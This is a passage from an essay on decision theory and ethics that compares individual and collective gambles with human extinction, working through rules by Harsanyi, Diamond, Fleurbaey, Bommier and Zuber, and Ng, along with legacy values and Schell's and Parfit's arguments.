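The expected number of deaths is 200 in each case. Sunstein would give priority to the threat to 200 million, because he thinks losing two-thirds of the American population is much more than a million times as bad as losing 200 people. A planner who only adds up deaths would pay the same to remove any of the three threats. Rheinberger and Treich note that it also makes no difference in the leading economic models of climate change whether deaths occur together.

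The effects on survivors sometimes give a reason to care whether people face a risk together or separately. The economist Thomas Schelling imagined a family of four who must fly and can choose among four aircraft, one of which is defective. Each person has a one-in-four chance of dying however they divide themselves up, but if they fly together, none of them will be left to grieve. The American president and vice-president, by contrast, travel separately because the country needs one of them to survive.

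Harsanyi's sum can include grief and bad government, since both lower the survivors' utilities. If the death of a tenth of humanity lowers each survivor's utility from 60 to 57, the average falls to 51.3. This is worse than the 54 from a collective gamble with a 10% chance that everyone dies, so grief counts in favour of the collective gamble. The survivors could also have children and rebuild, which counts heavily against the collective gamble if the lives of those future people matter. Several economists reject Harsanyi's sum even when the population is fixed and nobody grieves.

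### Diamond and fair chances

The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that the sum of utilities ignores whether people had a fair chance. Fleurbaey (2009), in *Assessing risky social situations*, presents Diamond's example with Ann and Bob. The planner can either give Ann a prize, which leaves her with a utility of 4 and Bob with 0, or toss a coin to decide who gets it. The sum is 4 whatever happens, so Harsanyi's planner is indifferent between the two options. Diamond thought the coin toss was better because it gives Bob a chance.

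This view gives up the premise that the planner maximises expected utility. If "Ann wins" and "Bob wins" are equally good, any gamble between them has the same expected utility as either one, so an expected utility maximiser cannot prefer a coin toss. A planner who agrees with Diamond might instead take the square root of each person's expected utility and add the results. If winning is worth 4 and losing is worth 0, giving Ann the prize scores √4 + √0 = 2, while the coin toss scores √2 + √2, or about 2.83.

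Under this rule, a change can count as an improvement even though it is certain to turn out badly. In Fleurbaey's example, a change in climate is equally likely to help the tropics and harm the far north and south, or to do the reverse. Suppose both regions have a utility of 2 now, and the change will leave one at 4.2 and the other at 0. Each region's expected utility rises to 2.1, so the change counts as an improvement. But a planner who dislikes inequality may consider both possible results much worse than the present, and knows that one of them will happen.

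We can also accept Diamond's intuition and keep the theorem if we count fair treatment as part of a person's utility, as Broome argues we can. Losing after a fair toss is then better for Bob than never having had a chance, so the sum of utilities is higher with the toss.

Whichever response is right, the objection doesn't count against collective gambles in particular. A lottery that kills a tenth of humanity and a 10% chance that everyone dies give each person the same chance of survival. Rheinberger and Treich point out that any rule based only on individual expected utilities will treat the two alike. Diamond's argument shows at most that both are better than killing a tenth of humanity identified in advance.

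### Keeney and equal risks

If it is fairer to give people equal chances, it might also be fairer to spread the risk of death evenly. In *Equity and Public Risk*, the decision analyst Ralph Keeney (1980) considered a planner who judges outcomes by the number of deaths and prefers to equalise independent risks. He showed that such a planner must be "risk prone", preferring a gamble over the number of deaths to the certainty of its average.

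Ann and Bob illustrate this too. Ann starts with a 30% chance of dying and Bob with a 10% chance. The planner can equalise the risks at 20% each.

| Independent risks | Nobody dies | One dies | Both die | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann 30%, Bob 10% | 63% | 34% | 3% | 0.4 |
| Ann 20%, Bob 20% | 64% | 32% | 4% | 0.4 |

Equalising the risks adds one percentage point to the chance that both people die and one point to the chance that neither dies. A planner who prefers the equal risks must therefore think that two deaths are less than twice as bad as one. But then they should also prefer an even chance that both people die to the certain death of one. Keeney concluded that a preference for equal risks conflicts with an aversion to catastrophes.

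Keeney's planner still maximises expected utility but gives up ex ante Pareto. Ann and Bob each have a 50% chance of survival whether the planner tosses one coin to decide whether both die or a separate coin for each, so ex ante Pareto implies that the two options are equally good. But a planner who thinks two deaths are less than twice as bad as one prefers the single coin.

Rheinberger and Treich note that the conflict depends on the risks being independent. If the planner can arrange for exactly one person to die and draw lots to decide which, the two people face equal risks and cannot both die.

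Many people don't share the preference that Keeney started from. *Equity and Public Risk: Some Empirical Results* (1982) reports that most respondents preferred the certain death of one unidentified person among N to an independent 1/N risk of death for each person. In a large group, the independent risks give a 37% chance of no deaths and a 26% chance of two or more. In any case, the desire to equalise risks gives no reason to refuse a collective gamble, because everyone in it already bears the same risk.

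### Fleurbaey and final outcomes

The economist Marc Fleurbaey also rejects ex ante Pareto, because he thinks it gives too much weight to preferences based on ignorance. For example, a planner might have to choose between giving Ann and Bob 2 each for certain and tossing a coin that leaves one of them at 4 and the other at 0. Ann and Bob are each indifferent before the toss, so ex ante Pareto requires the planner to be indifferent too. But everyone knows that one of them will lose the toss and would have preferred the certain 2, and the planner can take that person's side without knowing who it will be.

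Fleurbaey replaces ex ante Pareto with weaker requirements. If everyone will end up equally well off whatever happens, the planner should follow their shared expected utility. If there is no risk, the planner should prefer an outcome that is better for everyone. The planner must never prefer an option that is certain to turn out worse than another.

These requirements lead to a rule with two steps. For each possible outcome, the planner finds the level of utility that, if everyone had it, would be as good as the actual distribution. The planner then takes the expected value of those levels. Suppose the planner finds each level by averaging the square roots of everyone's utilities and squaring the result. If one person has 4 and the other has 0, the average root is 1, so the outcome is only as good as 1 each. The coin toss therefore scores 1, while a certain 2 for each person scores 2. A toss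 that leaves both at 4 or both at 0 also scores 2, because it creates no inequality.

On this rule, the collective gamble in the running example keeps its threshold of 40%. If everyone in a large population instead takes a separate gamble with a probability p of death, a fraction p of them die and the rest reach 100. This is as good as everyone having 100 × (1 − p)², which is above 60 only if p is below about 22.5%. The planner should therefore be more willing to let humanity take one shared gamble than to let everyone take their own at the same odds. The two disasters are also no longer equivalent, since a 10% chance that everyone dies still scores 54 but the certain death of a tenth of the population scores only 48.6.

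Fleurbaey anticipates the objection that a disaster for everyone must be avoided no matter what. He calls this view an illusion that tempts us only because we worry that a catastrophe for one generation threatens the existence of the next. His model excludes that worry by assuming a fixed population that already includes everyone who matters. His answer is reasonable under that assumption, but in a real gamble with extinction the worry is justified, so his argument doesn't show that extinction is no worse than scattered deaths.

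The rule has another odd feature, which Fleurbaey discusses at length. If the population includes people who have already died, their lives affect which risks we should take now. If we add to the running example an equal number of dead people whose lives had a utility of 60, again using square roots, the threshold for the living falls from 40% to 29%. If the dead had lives worth only 20, the threshold falls to 32%. It is hard to see why a discovery about living standards in ancient Egypt should change the risk that people may take today.

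Fleurbaey replies that it is sensible to worry about falling below the level of our ancestors, and compares this to the idea of sustainability. He also proves that if the planner must instead respect the wishes of any group that shares a risk equally while everyone else is unaffected, Fleurbaey's other requirements lead back to a weighted sum, and the planner can no longer object to inequality.

### Bommier and Zuber on catastrophe

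It is possible to depart from ex ante Pareto in the opposite direction and be more cautious about shared risks. Bommier and Zuber (2008), in *Can preferences for catastrophe avoidance reconcile social discounting with intergenerational equity?*, apply the principle only when people's risks are independent. They keep the premise that the planner maximises expected utility, and they also require the planner to be impartial and to ignore how well the dead lived. The planner's utility then has the form

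U = [1 − (1 − εu₁)(1 − εu₂)(1 − εu₃) …] / ε,

where u₁, u₂ and so on are the individual utilities. The number ε (epsilon) measures aversion to catastrophe. As it approaches zero, the formula turns into Harsanyi's sum. A positive ε means that the planner dislikes deaths that come together, and a negative ε means that the planner prefers them.

In the running example, we divide every utility by 100, so each person has a utility of 0.6 now, 1 after a win and 0 if they die. Let ε be 0.5. If people take separate gambles, the planner accepts a risk of up to 40% for each of them, however many there are, but if they share one gamble, the threshold depends on the number of people.

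| People sharing the gamble | Collective threshold |
|---|---|
| 1 | 40% |
| 2 | 32% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 2.7% |
| 20 | 0.08% |

With 36 people, the threshold is below Compton's three in a million. The planner is this cautious because U can never exceed 1/ε, which is 2 here. Ten people at 0.6 already bring U to 97% of that limit, so a win adds very little, while a loss takes away almost everything.

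This planner treats individual and collective gambles very differently, as many people think we should. But the planner also refuses gambles that everyone involved wants to take. If ten people would each accept a 39% risk of death, the planner still forbids them to share a 3% risk for the same prize. The result also depends heavily on ε, which the premises don't determine. If ε is 0.05 instead of 0.5, the threshold for ten people is 35%.

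Bommier and Zuber designed the formula for generations that might never exist, and they give non-existence a utility of 0. In that setting, a planner averse to catastrophe would rather give up the last generation for certain than take an even chance of losing the last two. The planner also discounts the future at a rate of p + (1 − p) × εu, where p is the chance that the world ends in any period and u is the utility of each generation. With p at 0.01% and εu at 1%, the rate is about 1.01%, nearly all of it from the aversion to catastrophe. Bommier and Zuber explain that the planner fears a world in which only a few generations ever live and make sacrifices for successors who never arrive, so aversion to catastrophe can be a reason to do less for future generations.

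The table compares the rules when Ann and Bob each have a utility of 1 if they live and 0 if they die. It uses square roots for Diamond's and Fleurbaey's rules and an ε of 0.5 for Bommier and Zuber's. Scores are comparable only within a row.

| Rule | One coin decides whether both die | Separate coins | A coin decides which one dies | Bob dies for certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harsanyi's sum | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
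| Diamond | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1 |
| Fleurbaey | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Bommier and Zuber | 0.75 | 0.875 | 1 | 1 |

Giving up ex ante Pareto is not enough to justify caution about extinction, because Fleurbaey gives it up and still ranks the shared risk as the best of the four options. Bommier and Zuber's planner ranks it as the worst.

### Kosonen on bounding the total

The previous section considered putting an upper bound on the value of a civilisation to avoid reckless bets. In *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (2022), Petra Kosonen argues that this also conflicts with ex ante Pareto. Kosonen shows that if we judge outcomes by total well-being and then put a bound on utility, we will sometimes have to choose an option that is better for no one and worse for someone.

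To illustrate the problem, suppose the planner's utility is 100 × T/(T + 100), where T is the total of Ann's and Bob's utilities. This formula has an upper bound of 100. The planner has two options.

- **Together:** both have 100 on heads and both have 0 on tails. The planner's expected utility is ½ × 66.7 + ½ × 0 = 33.3.
- **Apart:** Ann has 98 and Bob has 0 on heads, while Ann has 0 and Bob has 100 on tails. The planner's expected utility is ½ × 49.5 + ½ × 50 = 49.7.

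The planner chooses the second option, although it lowers Ann's expected utility from 50 to 49 and leaves Bob's at 50. This happens because the formula is curved, so the second hundred units of well-being are worth less than the first hundred. Harsanyi's premises rule out this choice. Any curve that levels off towards a bound will produce similar cases.

A bound on each person's utility doesn't cause this problem, because each person's utility still counts in full whatever happens to the others. If no life can be worth more than 100, the total for eight billion people cannot exceed 800 billion. If everyone is at 60, no prize for those same people can justify a shared risk above 40%. The bound therefore protects a fixed population from reckless gambles, but not a civilisation that could grow, because a trillion people could have a total of 100 trillion, and a larger population could have more.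 To limit the value of adding people, we would need a separate bound on the total.

Someone who wants that bound could reject ex ante Pareto, but would need a good reason. Fleurbaey rejects the principle to avoid inequality, but that reason doesn't help here because the bounded planner chooses the more unequal option. Bommier and Zuber's reason fits better, because the planner is trying to avoid the outcome in which both people get nothing.

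It is also unclear how ex ante Pareto applies to people who might never exist. Harsanyi's theorem assumes that the same people exist in every outcome. Mogensen (2024), in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, argues that if a person exists in only some of a gamble's outcomes, it makes no sense to say how well off they can expect to be under it. His argument concerns risk-weighted utility, but the same difficulty arises for ordinary expected utility. Most of the people who would never live because of extinction are in this position. Bommier and Zuber avoid the difficulty by giving non-existence a utility of 0, but on a person-affecting view there is no one for whom 0 would be the right value. Harsanyi's theorem therefore strongly supports carrying the threshold over when only people alive now are at stake, but supports it much less when everyone who might live later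 is at stake too.

### Evolution and common risk

Many people feel that a shared risk is worse than separate risks of the same size, even when they set future generations aside. The economists Arthur Robson and Larry Samuelson modelled how natural selection could produce this attitude. In their approach, selection favours the type of organism that multiplies fastest over many generations, and how fast a type multiplies depends on whether its members succeed and fail together.

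If each member of a type has an even chance of leaving four offspring or one, the type's growth depends on whether the risks are independent or shared. If they are independent, about half the members leave four offspring in every generation, and a large population multiplies by 2.5 each time. If they are shared, so that everyone has four offspring in a good season and one in a bad season, the population typically quadruples as often as it stays the same size, which is equivalent to doubling in every generation. A cautious type whose members always leave 2.2 offspring would grow more slowly than the type with independent risks but faster than the type with shared risks.

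| Type | Typical number of descendants per founder after ten generations |
|---|---|
| Independent risks | 9,537 |
| Always 2.2 offspring | 2,656 |
| Common risk | 1,024 |

If the type that takes the common risk left no offspring in a bad season, it would die out in the first one, however many offspring it had in good seasons. For common risks, selection therefore favours something like the Kelly rule, which rules out taking any chance of losing everything. We may have inherited a special fear of shared disasters because our ancestors belonged to groups that avoided them.

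This might explain the attitude, but it doesn't justify it. Each organism has the same even chance of four offspring or one, whether the risk is common or independent. The expected number of descendants after ten generations is 9,537 in both cases, because the average under common risk includes the rare run of ten good seasons that would leave more than a million. Selection favours the type with the most descendants in a typical run of seasons, but people deciding whether to accept a risk usually have other aims.

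## Heirs, legacy and the loss of everything valued

Many of those aims concern what happens after a person's death. Parents save for children who will outlive them, and researchers begin work that others will have to finish. Most of this legacy survives if one person gambles their own life and loses, but none of it survives if a collective gamble kills everyone.

### Adding a legacy to the running example

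Suppose the person in the running example, whose life is worth 60 now, 100 after a win and 0 if they die, also has a legacy worth 100. It includes their children, a school they helped to found and the future of humanity in general. For simplicity, let their total utility be the sum of life and legacy, which is 160 now and 200 after a win. If they die alone, the legacy is still worth 100, so the threshold for an individual gamble is

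(200 − 160) / (200 − 100) = 40%.

This is the same as before, because the legacy adds 100 to every outcome and cancels out. If everyone dies together, the total falls to 0, and the threshold for the collective gamble is

(200 − 160) / (200 − 0) = 20%.

| Value of the legacy | Individual threshold | Collective threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 40% |
| 100 | 40% | 20% |
| 300 | 40% | 10% |
| 900 | 40% | 4% |
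| 3,900 | 40% | 1% |
| 13.3 million | 40% | 3 in a million |

The individual threshold stays at 40% only if the person's death doesn't reduce the value of their legacy. If they have young children, their death might cut that value from 100 to 75, and their threshold would fall to 40/125, or 32%. Life insurance could offset some of the loss to the legacy.

The prize may also improve the legacy. A pay rise for everyone now alive might leave the legacy at 100, but a cure for cancer would help every later generation. If a win raises the legacy's value by two-thirds, as it does the value of the person's own life, the legacy goes from 100 to 166.7 and the total reaches 266.7. The collective threshold is then 106.7/266.7, which is 40% again.

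But a prize that good would also justify a larger risk to one person. Someone who could win it by risking only their own life would still have the legacy of 100 if they lost, so their threshold would be 106.7/166.7, or 64%. Whatever the prize, a person whose legacy would survive them should accept less risk in a collective gamble than in an individual one.

### Dying for a legacy

A person can have good reason to accept certain death for the sake of their legacy. Suppose a parent, who values their own life at 60 and their legacy at 100, sees their child drowning. If the parent stays on the shore, the legacy falls to 20, and the total is 60 + 20 = 80. If the parent dies saving the child, the total is 0 + 100 = 100. Dying to save the child is the better option, so no risk of death is too high.

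We can roughly measure how much a person values their legacy by asking how large a risk of human extinction would have to be before they would give their life to remove it. Someone with a life worth 60 and a legacy worth 100 should do so if the risk is above 60/160, or 37.5%. Someone who would die to remove a 1% risk must have a legacy worth about 5,940, so their threshold for the collective gamble is about 0.7%. For that threshold to fall to three in a million, a person would have to be willing to die to remove an extinction risk of one in 222,000. Some people may care about humanity that much, but they are probably rare.

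The philosopher Karl Jaspers thought humanity could be in the same position as the parent. In a 1958 book on the nuclear threat, he argued that a free life is worth more than mere existence, and that we may therefore stake and sacrifice all life for it, as well as our own. In *The Fate of the Earth* (1982), a bestseller about nuclear war, the *New Yorker* journalist Jonathan Schell replied that an individual can die for others but mankind cannot, "since it includes all possible others within itself". Socrates accepted death for his principles, but he was also serving Athens, which survived him.

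On these numbers, Schell is right about certain extinction. It takes both the person's life and their legacy to 0, so it can't be better than a present worth 160. But Jaspers wrote of staking life as well as sacrificing it. Someone who accepts a 19% risk of extinction for a large enough prize does so for the sake of everyone who will enjoy the prize if the gamble succeeds. Schell says that nobody is proposing the voluntary suicide of everyone on earth. He objects to the gamble because one or two countries would be risking the lives of all the others. That is a good reason to ask who may decide, but it doesn't show that the threshold is zero.

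Some people also value things that could outlast humanity. If half of the person's legacy lies in forests and wild animals that would survive, extinction leaves them with 50 and the threshold rises to 40/150, or 27%. Schell is reluctant to count such things. He thinks beauty goes to waste when nobody sees it, and that a Christian could not offer God the corpse of mankind. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng (2018), in *Global Extinction and Animal Welfare*, instead values welfare wherever it occurs. He asks whether it would be an advance if artificial minds capable of much greater happiness replaced us, though he doubts such minds will be possible for many centuries.

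### An upper bound on everything a person values

Now suppose that the person's utility, which covers everything they care about, including their legacy, cannot exceed 200. Since it already stands at 160, no prize can add more than 40 or justify a risk of extinction above 20%. A cure for cancer cannot bring the threshold back to 40%, because that would require a total utility of 266.7. In an individual gamble that leaves the legacy intact, the threshold is still 40%.

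The limit on acceptable risk is higher for someone further from the bound. For someone at 100 out of 200, a good enough prize could justify a 50% risk. Someone who thinks the world is miserable might therefore seem to have a reason to gamble with it.

However, the person's present utility has to include the future they expect if nobody takes the gamble. If safe research would produce a cure for cancer in 50 years anyway, most of the cure's value to later generations is already part of the 160, and the gamble would only bring the cure forward. People who are unhappy with the present but optimistic about the future have the most to gain from waiting.

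### The end of births

So far the legacy has just been a number. In *The Fate of the Earth*, Schell tries to explain what people would lose if humanity came to an end. He compares two catastrophes. In the first, a nuclear war kills billions of people, but a few million survive and their descendants may one day repopulate the world. In the second, someone releases a substance that sterilises everyone but does no other harm, so humanity dies out without anyone dying early. Schell calls this loss of future generations a second death, separate from the deaths of the people now alive.

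The sterilising substance lets us set aside the person's own death. Suppose a win still raises the value of their life from 60 to 100, and a loss sterilises everyone. If they have no legacy and no wish for children, the value is 60 whether they lose or refuse to play, so they should accept any risk. If they also have a legacy worth 100, a loss reduces the total from 160 to 60, and the highest risk they should accept is 40/140, or about 29%.

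A loss could also make their remaining years worse. In *The Afterlife*, two lectures about our reliance on the people who will live after us, the philosopher Samuel Scheffler (2012) asks his audience to imagine that they will live to a normal age but that an asteroid will destroy the earth 30 days after they die. He thinks most people would feel what he calls profound dismay, even though they would not live to see it, and that much of what they had planned to do would no longer seem worth doing.

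According to Scheffler, projects are especially vulnerable if they may take a very long time to succeed, or if they are valuable mainly because they will benefit many people for a long time. Cancer research is vulnerable for both reasons, since today's work may be only a small step towards a cure, and even a cure found tomorrow would not be used for long. The same applies to much political activism, building and institutional reform. He is less sure about art and scholarship, which have no practical aim but need an audience.

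The asteroid also kills everyone's friends and children, and Scheffler admits that this may hide the other reactions. His mass infertility scenario avoids this problem. He expects people in a world without children to suffer "apathy, anomie, and despair", according to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *Death and the Afterlife*, the book that grew out of the lectures. The reviewer contrasts this with personal mortality, since many people who no longer hope for a religious afterlife still value their work and relationships. It seems easier to keep valuing our projects when we know that we will die than when we know that humanity will.

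Philosophers disagree about how far this would go. Mark Johnston, writing about *Death and the Afterlife* in Boston Review, suggests that people might lose interest even in simple pleasures that have nothing to do with the future. Harry Frankfurt, who responded to the original lectures, doubted this. He thought people would still care about comfort, pleasure and anything else they valued for its own sake, and that they might replace cancer research with other worthwhile projects and find their lives no emptier. Scheffler concedes that his predictions are unverifiable guesswork, and he claims to speak only for people who share his attitudes.

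Suppose he is right, and half the value of the person's life depends on there being later generations. Mass sterilisation then leaves them at 30 instead of 60, and their threshold falls from 29% to 24% (40/170). If all of that value depends on later generations, the threshold is 20%, the same as for sudden extinction.

Scheffler's argument doesn't lower the threshold for sudden extinction any further, because extinction already reduces the value of everything to 0. But it does give people a reason to avoid living under a known threat. If years of worrying about a disaster that never comes would take 5 off the value of a win, the threshold for a sudden disaster would fall from 20% to 35/195, or about 18%.

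### Ninety-nine per cent or everyone

Sterilising everyone would prevent future people from existing without killing anyone alive today. In 1984 the philosopher Derek Parfit compared the loss of future people with the deaths of present ones by considering three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He expected most people to think the difference between peace and the first war was greater than the difference between the two wars. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater, because the surviving 1% could rebuild and the history of civilisation might have hardly begun.

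We can check this with Broome's estimate that extinction would prevent tens of trillions of lives. If we assume 20 trillion and a present population of eight billion, the war that kills 99% ends 7.92 billion lives. Killing the remaining 80 million would also prevent the 20 trillion lives that would have followed, so the last 1% adds about 2,500 times as much to the loss as the first 99%. If only people now alive count, it adds about a hundredth as much.

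Parfit's ranking also depends on whether the survivors would recover. If they had only a 50% chance, a war that killed 99% of people would reduce the expected number of future lives by ten trillion, and killing the remaining 1% would reduce it by about ten trillion more. With these numbers, killing the last 1% is worse than killing the first 99% only if recovery is more likely than not.

We can include future people in the threshold formula by assuming that each would have a life worth 60, like the eight billion people alive now, and adding up everyone's utility. Ng cites larger estimates of their number from the astronomer Carl Sagan, who expected 500 trillion people, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who gives a figure of ten thousand trillion.

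| Future people | Threshold if a win helps only people alive now | Threshold if a win helps future people just as much |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 40% |
| 20 trillion | 1 in 3,750 | 40% |
| 500 trillion | 1 in 94,000 | 40% |
| 10,000 trillion | 1 in 1.9 million | 40% |

Reaching Compton's three in a million would require about 1,800 trillion future people and a prize that benefited none of them. If the prize would raise every future life from 60 to 100, the number of future people makes no difference. Parfit's comparison is therefore a strong argument against risking extinction for a temporary gain, such as victory in a war or a few decades of faster growth, but a much weaker one against risking it for something that would improve life permanently.

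### Renewable people

The writer and former trader Nassim Taleb says "I am renewable, not humanity or the ecosystem" in a passage that Kurt Cobb quotes in Resilience's *Ruin is forever (revisited)* (2018). Taleb adds that a person has a limited shelf life, whereas humanity ought to last forever.

Taleb supports this with the familiar problem of repeated risks, in which a gambler who goes bust on day 28 can't play on day 29. Individuals face this problem too, but humanity can expect to face it for much longer. A one-in-10,000 annual risk of death adds up to only 0.8% over an 80-year life, while the same annual risk of extinction adds up to 63% over 10,000 years.

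It is less clear in what sense a person is renewable. Children and colleagues can carry on a dead person's work, so most of the legacy survives, but they don't replace the 60 that the person's life was worth to that person. Taleb's remark therefore seems to mean only that the legacy survives an individual gamble but not a collective one, and a person with no interest in a legacy has no reason to accept the remark. Taleb also goes too far in the other direction when he calls anything that hinders individual or collective survival irrational, in a passage that Arnold Kling quotes in his review for Econlib. Taken literally, this would make it irrational for the parent to save the drowning child.

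### An infinite stake

Schell thinks it is a mistake to treat extinction, as all of these arguments do, as a very large loss that can still be weighed against a prize. The philosopher Günther Anders had already written in Dissent (1956) that people were now mortal as a group as well as individually. Schell argues that every earlier risk fell within "the frame of life", because somebody would be left to learn from the failure and try again. Extinction would destroy the frame itself, and he concludes that we have "no right to gamble" with the frame. He accepts that a nuclear war might well spare the species, but says that because "a fraction of infinity is still infinity", we should treat the possibility of extinction as if it were a certainty.

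One of his reasons is that we have no standard for measuring the value of humanity. We call things useful, just or beautiful by reference to people, so asking whether humanity is useful or good is like asking about the goodness of goodness. He is right that nobody would be left to judge the world after extinction. But people can't judge anything after their own death either, and they can still compare that death with other outcomes while they are alive. Scheffler's audience can do the same with the asteroid.

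Other critics objected to the arithmetic. *Nuclear weapons, extinction, and the Anthropocene* (van Munster and Sylvest, 2021) recounts that the political scientist Joseph Nye called Schell's step from possible extinction to certain extinction "a verbal sleight-of-hand". Van Munster and Sylvest think Schell's position as a whole was subtler than his critics allowed, but Nye's objection to this step seems correct. If a 1% risk of extinction and a 50% risk are both infinitely bad, there is no point in reducing the risk from 50% to 1%. Schell wanted governments to reduce the danger, so he needed the size of the risk to matter.

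The political theorist Matthew Rendall (2017), in *Pascalian Wagering and Catastrophic Risk*, shows that an infinite loss would give no guidance. He compares the problem to Pascal's wager, the argument that we should try to believe in God because even a small chance of eternal bliss outweighs anything we would give up on earth. Alan Hájek pointed out that someone who ignores the wager and goes out for a hamburger might still end up believing in God. If there is any chance of that, going out for the hamburger also has infinite expected value.

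Rendall applies the same reasoning to climate change. Burning as much fossil fuel as possible might destroy civilisation, but it might also provoke voters into electing a green government that saves it. Cutting emissions could conceivably cause a worldwide depression, bring militarists to power and end in nuclear war. None of these side effects is likely, but if extinction is infinitely bad, any chance of it makes an option infinitely bad. A rule that forbids every action with some risk of extinction would therefore forbid cutting emissions, increasing them and doing nothing.

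Schell doesn't accept what his own arithmetic implies either. If extinction were infinitely bad, even the slightest reduction in the risk would justify any finite loss, including the loss of every political freedom. He explicitly denies this. He complains that during the détente of the 1970s the Soviet authorities accused their critics of wrecking the peace, and that Nixon presented his abuses of the Constitution as a small sacrifice for it. Schell is surely right to refuse to trade away freedom on those terms, but refusing requires giving extinction a finite weight.

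Rendall concludes that extinction would be an enormous but finite loss. This keeps most of the appeal of Schell's position, because a small chance of an enormous loss can still decide what we should do. In Rendall's example, a homeowner consults two advisers about fire insurance. One puts the yearly risk of fire at one in 10,000, and the other puts it at one in 1,000. The homeowner thinks the first has a 60% chance of being right and the second a 40% chance. A policy that pays $500,000 is then worth about $230 a year, of which $200 comes from the estimate the homeowner thinks is probably wrong. The homeowner should buy the policy if it costs $200 a year, but not if it costs $300. If the loss were infinite, they should buy it at any price.

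Rendall also thinks that a finite loss can justify the philosopher Hans Jonas's rule that we should give well-founded fears of catastrophe priority over equally well-founded hopes. Working out the costs and benefits every time would be impractical, and Rendall worries that people would take the gambles too lightly. So he would rule out a few apocalyptic risks, such as runaway climate change and nuclear war, where we have good evidence that one course of action is more dangerous than another. He keeps the list short to avoid a danger raised by the economist William Nordhaus, who warned that infinite fear could lead countries into preventive wars over distant threats.

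### Very cautious or extremely cautious

Whether the loss is finite depends partly on how long humanity can last and how good life can become. In *Should we be very cautious or extremely cautious on measures that may involve our destruction?* (1991), Ng defines extreme caution as refusing to do anything that might reduce humanity's chance of survival. He argues that we would have to be extremely cautious if humanity's expected future welfare were infinite, unless the gain were infinite too, but that we only have to be very cautious if that welfare is finite.

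An infinite future would also cause trouble for people who care less about later generations than about themselves. Suppose they count ten units of future welfare as equal to one of their own. A tenth of infinity is still infinite, so in any choice that affects survival they would have to act as if they cared about both equally. They might try to keep their bias by accepting, say, a 0.1% risk of extinction in return for a certain gain. But future people would lose infinitely much from that risk, so they would give up any finite amount of other help to reduce it slightly. Whatever the terms, both sides would prefer to change them, so they would never reach a lasting agreement.

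Ng's reason for thinking that the future is finite starts with a simple model. Suppose humanity faces a constant yearly risk of extinction r, and its total welfare is W now and grows at a rate i. If r is greater than i, expected future welfare is

W / (r − i).

If i is at least as large as r, expected welfare is infinite. Ng guesses that r is about 0.01% a year. World population was growing by more than 1% a year when he wrote, so the future might appear to have infinite value.

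He replies that no such growth can last. At 1% a year, the population would be more than 10^86 times its present size after 20,000 years, and human bodies alone would need more mass than there is within 20,000 light years. Even if people could travel at the speed of light, doubling the time available would increase the mass within reach only eightfold. There is also a limit to how happy a human brain can be. Genetic engineering might raise that limit a million or a trillion times, but Ng doesn't think it could remove the limit.

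This depends on r staying above zero. If r shrank fast enough to give humanity some chance of surviving forever, even constant welfare would add up to an infinite total. Ng thinks the laws of physics probably rule this out, though he admits nobody knows for certain whether the universe is a closed system that must run down. Broome is more confident that the loss is finite. Even if both are wrong, extreme caution doesn't follow, because every option would then carry an infinite expected loss, as Rendall objects.

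If the risk of extinction is 0.01% a year and there is no growth, the future is worth 10,000 years of present welfare. An extra three-in-a-million risk of extinction is then equivalent to losing 0.03 years of everyone's welfare, or about 11 days. A 1% rise in welfare that lasts a century is worth about one year, so it justifies a risk of up to about one in 10,000. A permanent 1% rise is worth about 100 years and justifies a risk of almost 1%.

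In *Justifying the precautionary principle with expected net-welfare maximization* (2017), Ng argues that the precautionary principle should mean only that we take more precautions where the benefits are larger relative to the costs. Ng sees no need for a separate principle that overrides this calculation.

### People who value only the living

Someone who cares only about people now alive will see no loss in extinction beyond the deaths it involves. They place no value on their legacy, and their threshold is 40% whether they die alone or with everyone else. Broome thinks many people are closer to this view than they realise. Most of us are appalled by the thought of extinction, but most of us also believe that adding people to the world is neither good nor bad in itself, which Broome calls the intuition of neutrality. If it is true, the tens of trillions of people who would never exist are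 no loss, and anyone who holds it has to explain why extinction is so much worse than the deaths it involves.

Scheffler offers one possible explanation. People can be attached to their language, their field of research or humanity itself, and want it to continue, without believing that unborn people are missing out. The legacy then counts because living people care about it, so the collective threshold falls even on a person-affecting view, but how far it falls depends on how much they care. With a legacy worth 100, it falls to 20%. Lowering it to one in 3,750 or below would require counting future people's welfare for its own sake, which is incompatible with the intuition of neutrality.

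The future could also be bad. Mogensen, in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, notes that Parfit returned to the subject in 2011, asked whether the good in human history would outweigh the suffering, and leaned towards thinking that it would. A pessimist might give the legacy a value of −50, so that the total is 10 now, 50 after a win and 0 after extinction. The pessimist's threshold for the collective gamble is then 40/50, or 80%. With a legacy below −60, extinction would be better than carrying on as now. Scheffler observes that hardly anyone reacts to the asteroid by adding up the joys and miseries it would end. This suggests that our dismay does not rest on a calculation, but it doesn't tell us how the calculation would come out.

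### When carrying on is also a gamble

All these examples assume that the alternative to the gamble is perfectly safe. If carrying on as now has a 10% chance of ending in extinction, the person with a legacy worth 100 has an expected utility of 144 instead of 160. A gamble that replaces this risk with its own is then worth taking if its risk is no more than 56/200, or 28%. In Ng's model, an action that permanently halves the yearly risk of extinction from 0.01% to 0.005% would double the value of the future, so it would be worth a one-off risk of up to 50%.

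Ng's 2018 lecture compares climate change to a flight that might have a bomb on board. He says you would probably change your flight if there were a 1% chance of a bomb, and that avoiding the end of the world is vastly more important. This is good advice if the alternative is safe. Ng thinks it nearly is, since he expects action on climate change to have few harmful side effects.

In the nuclear debate, people disagreed about which policy was the more dangerous gamble. Schell wanted to abolish nuclear weapons, though he accepted that deterrence had probably helped to restrain the superpowers. The Harvard Nuclear Study Group thought that abolition was dangerous and that living with the weapons was the only hope. Suppose that keeping them carried a 0.1% risk of extinction every year, and that abolishing them carried a 5% risk during the transition and none afterwards. Schell's rule against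 gambling would forbid both options, because each risks extinction. Over 50 years, keeping the weapons would be very slightly safer, with a total risk of 4.9%. Over a century, that risk would rise to 9.5%, almost twice the risk of abolition. So someone who cared only about the next few decades should keep the weapons, but someone who cared about their great-grandchildren should abolish them.

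## Whose attitude to risk should count when some decide for all

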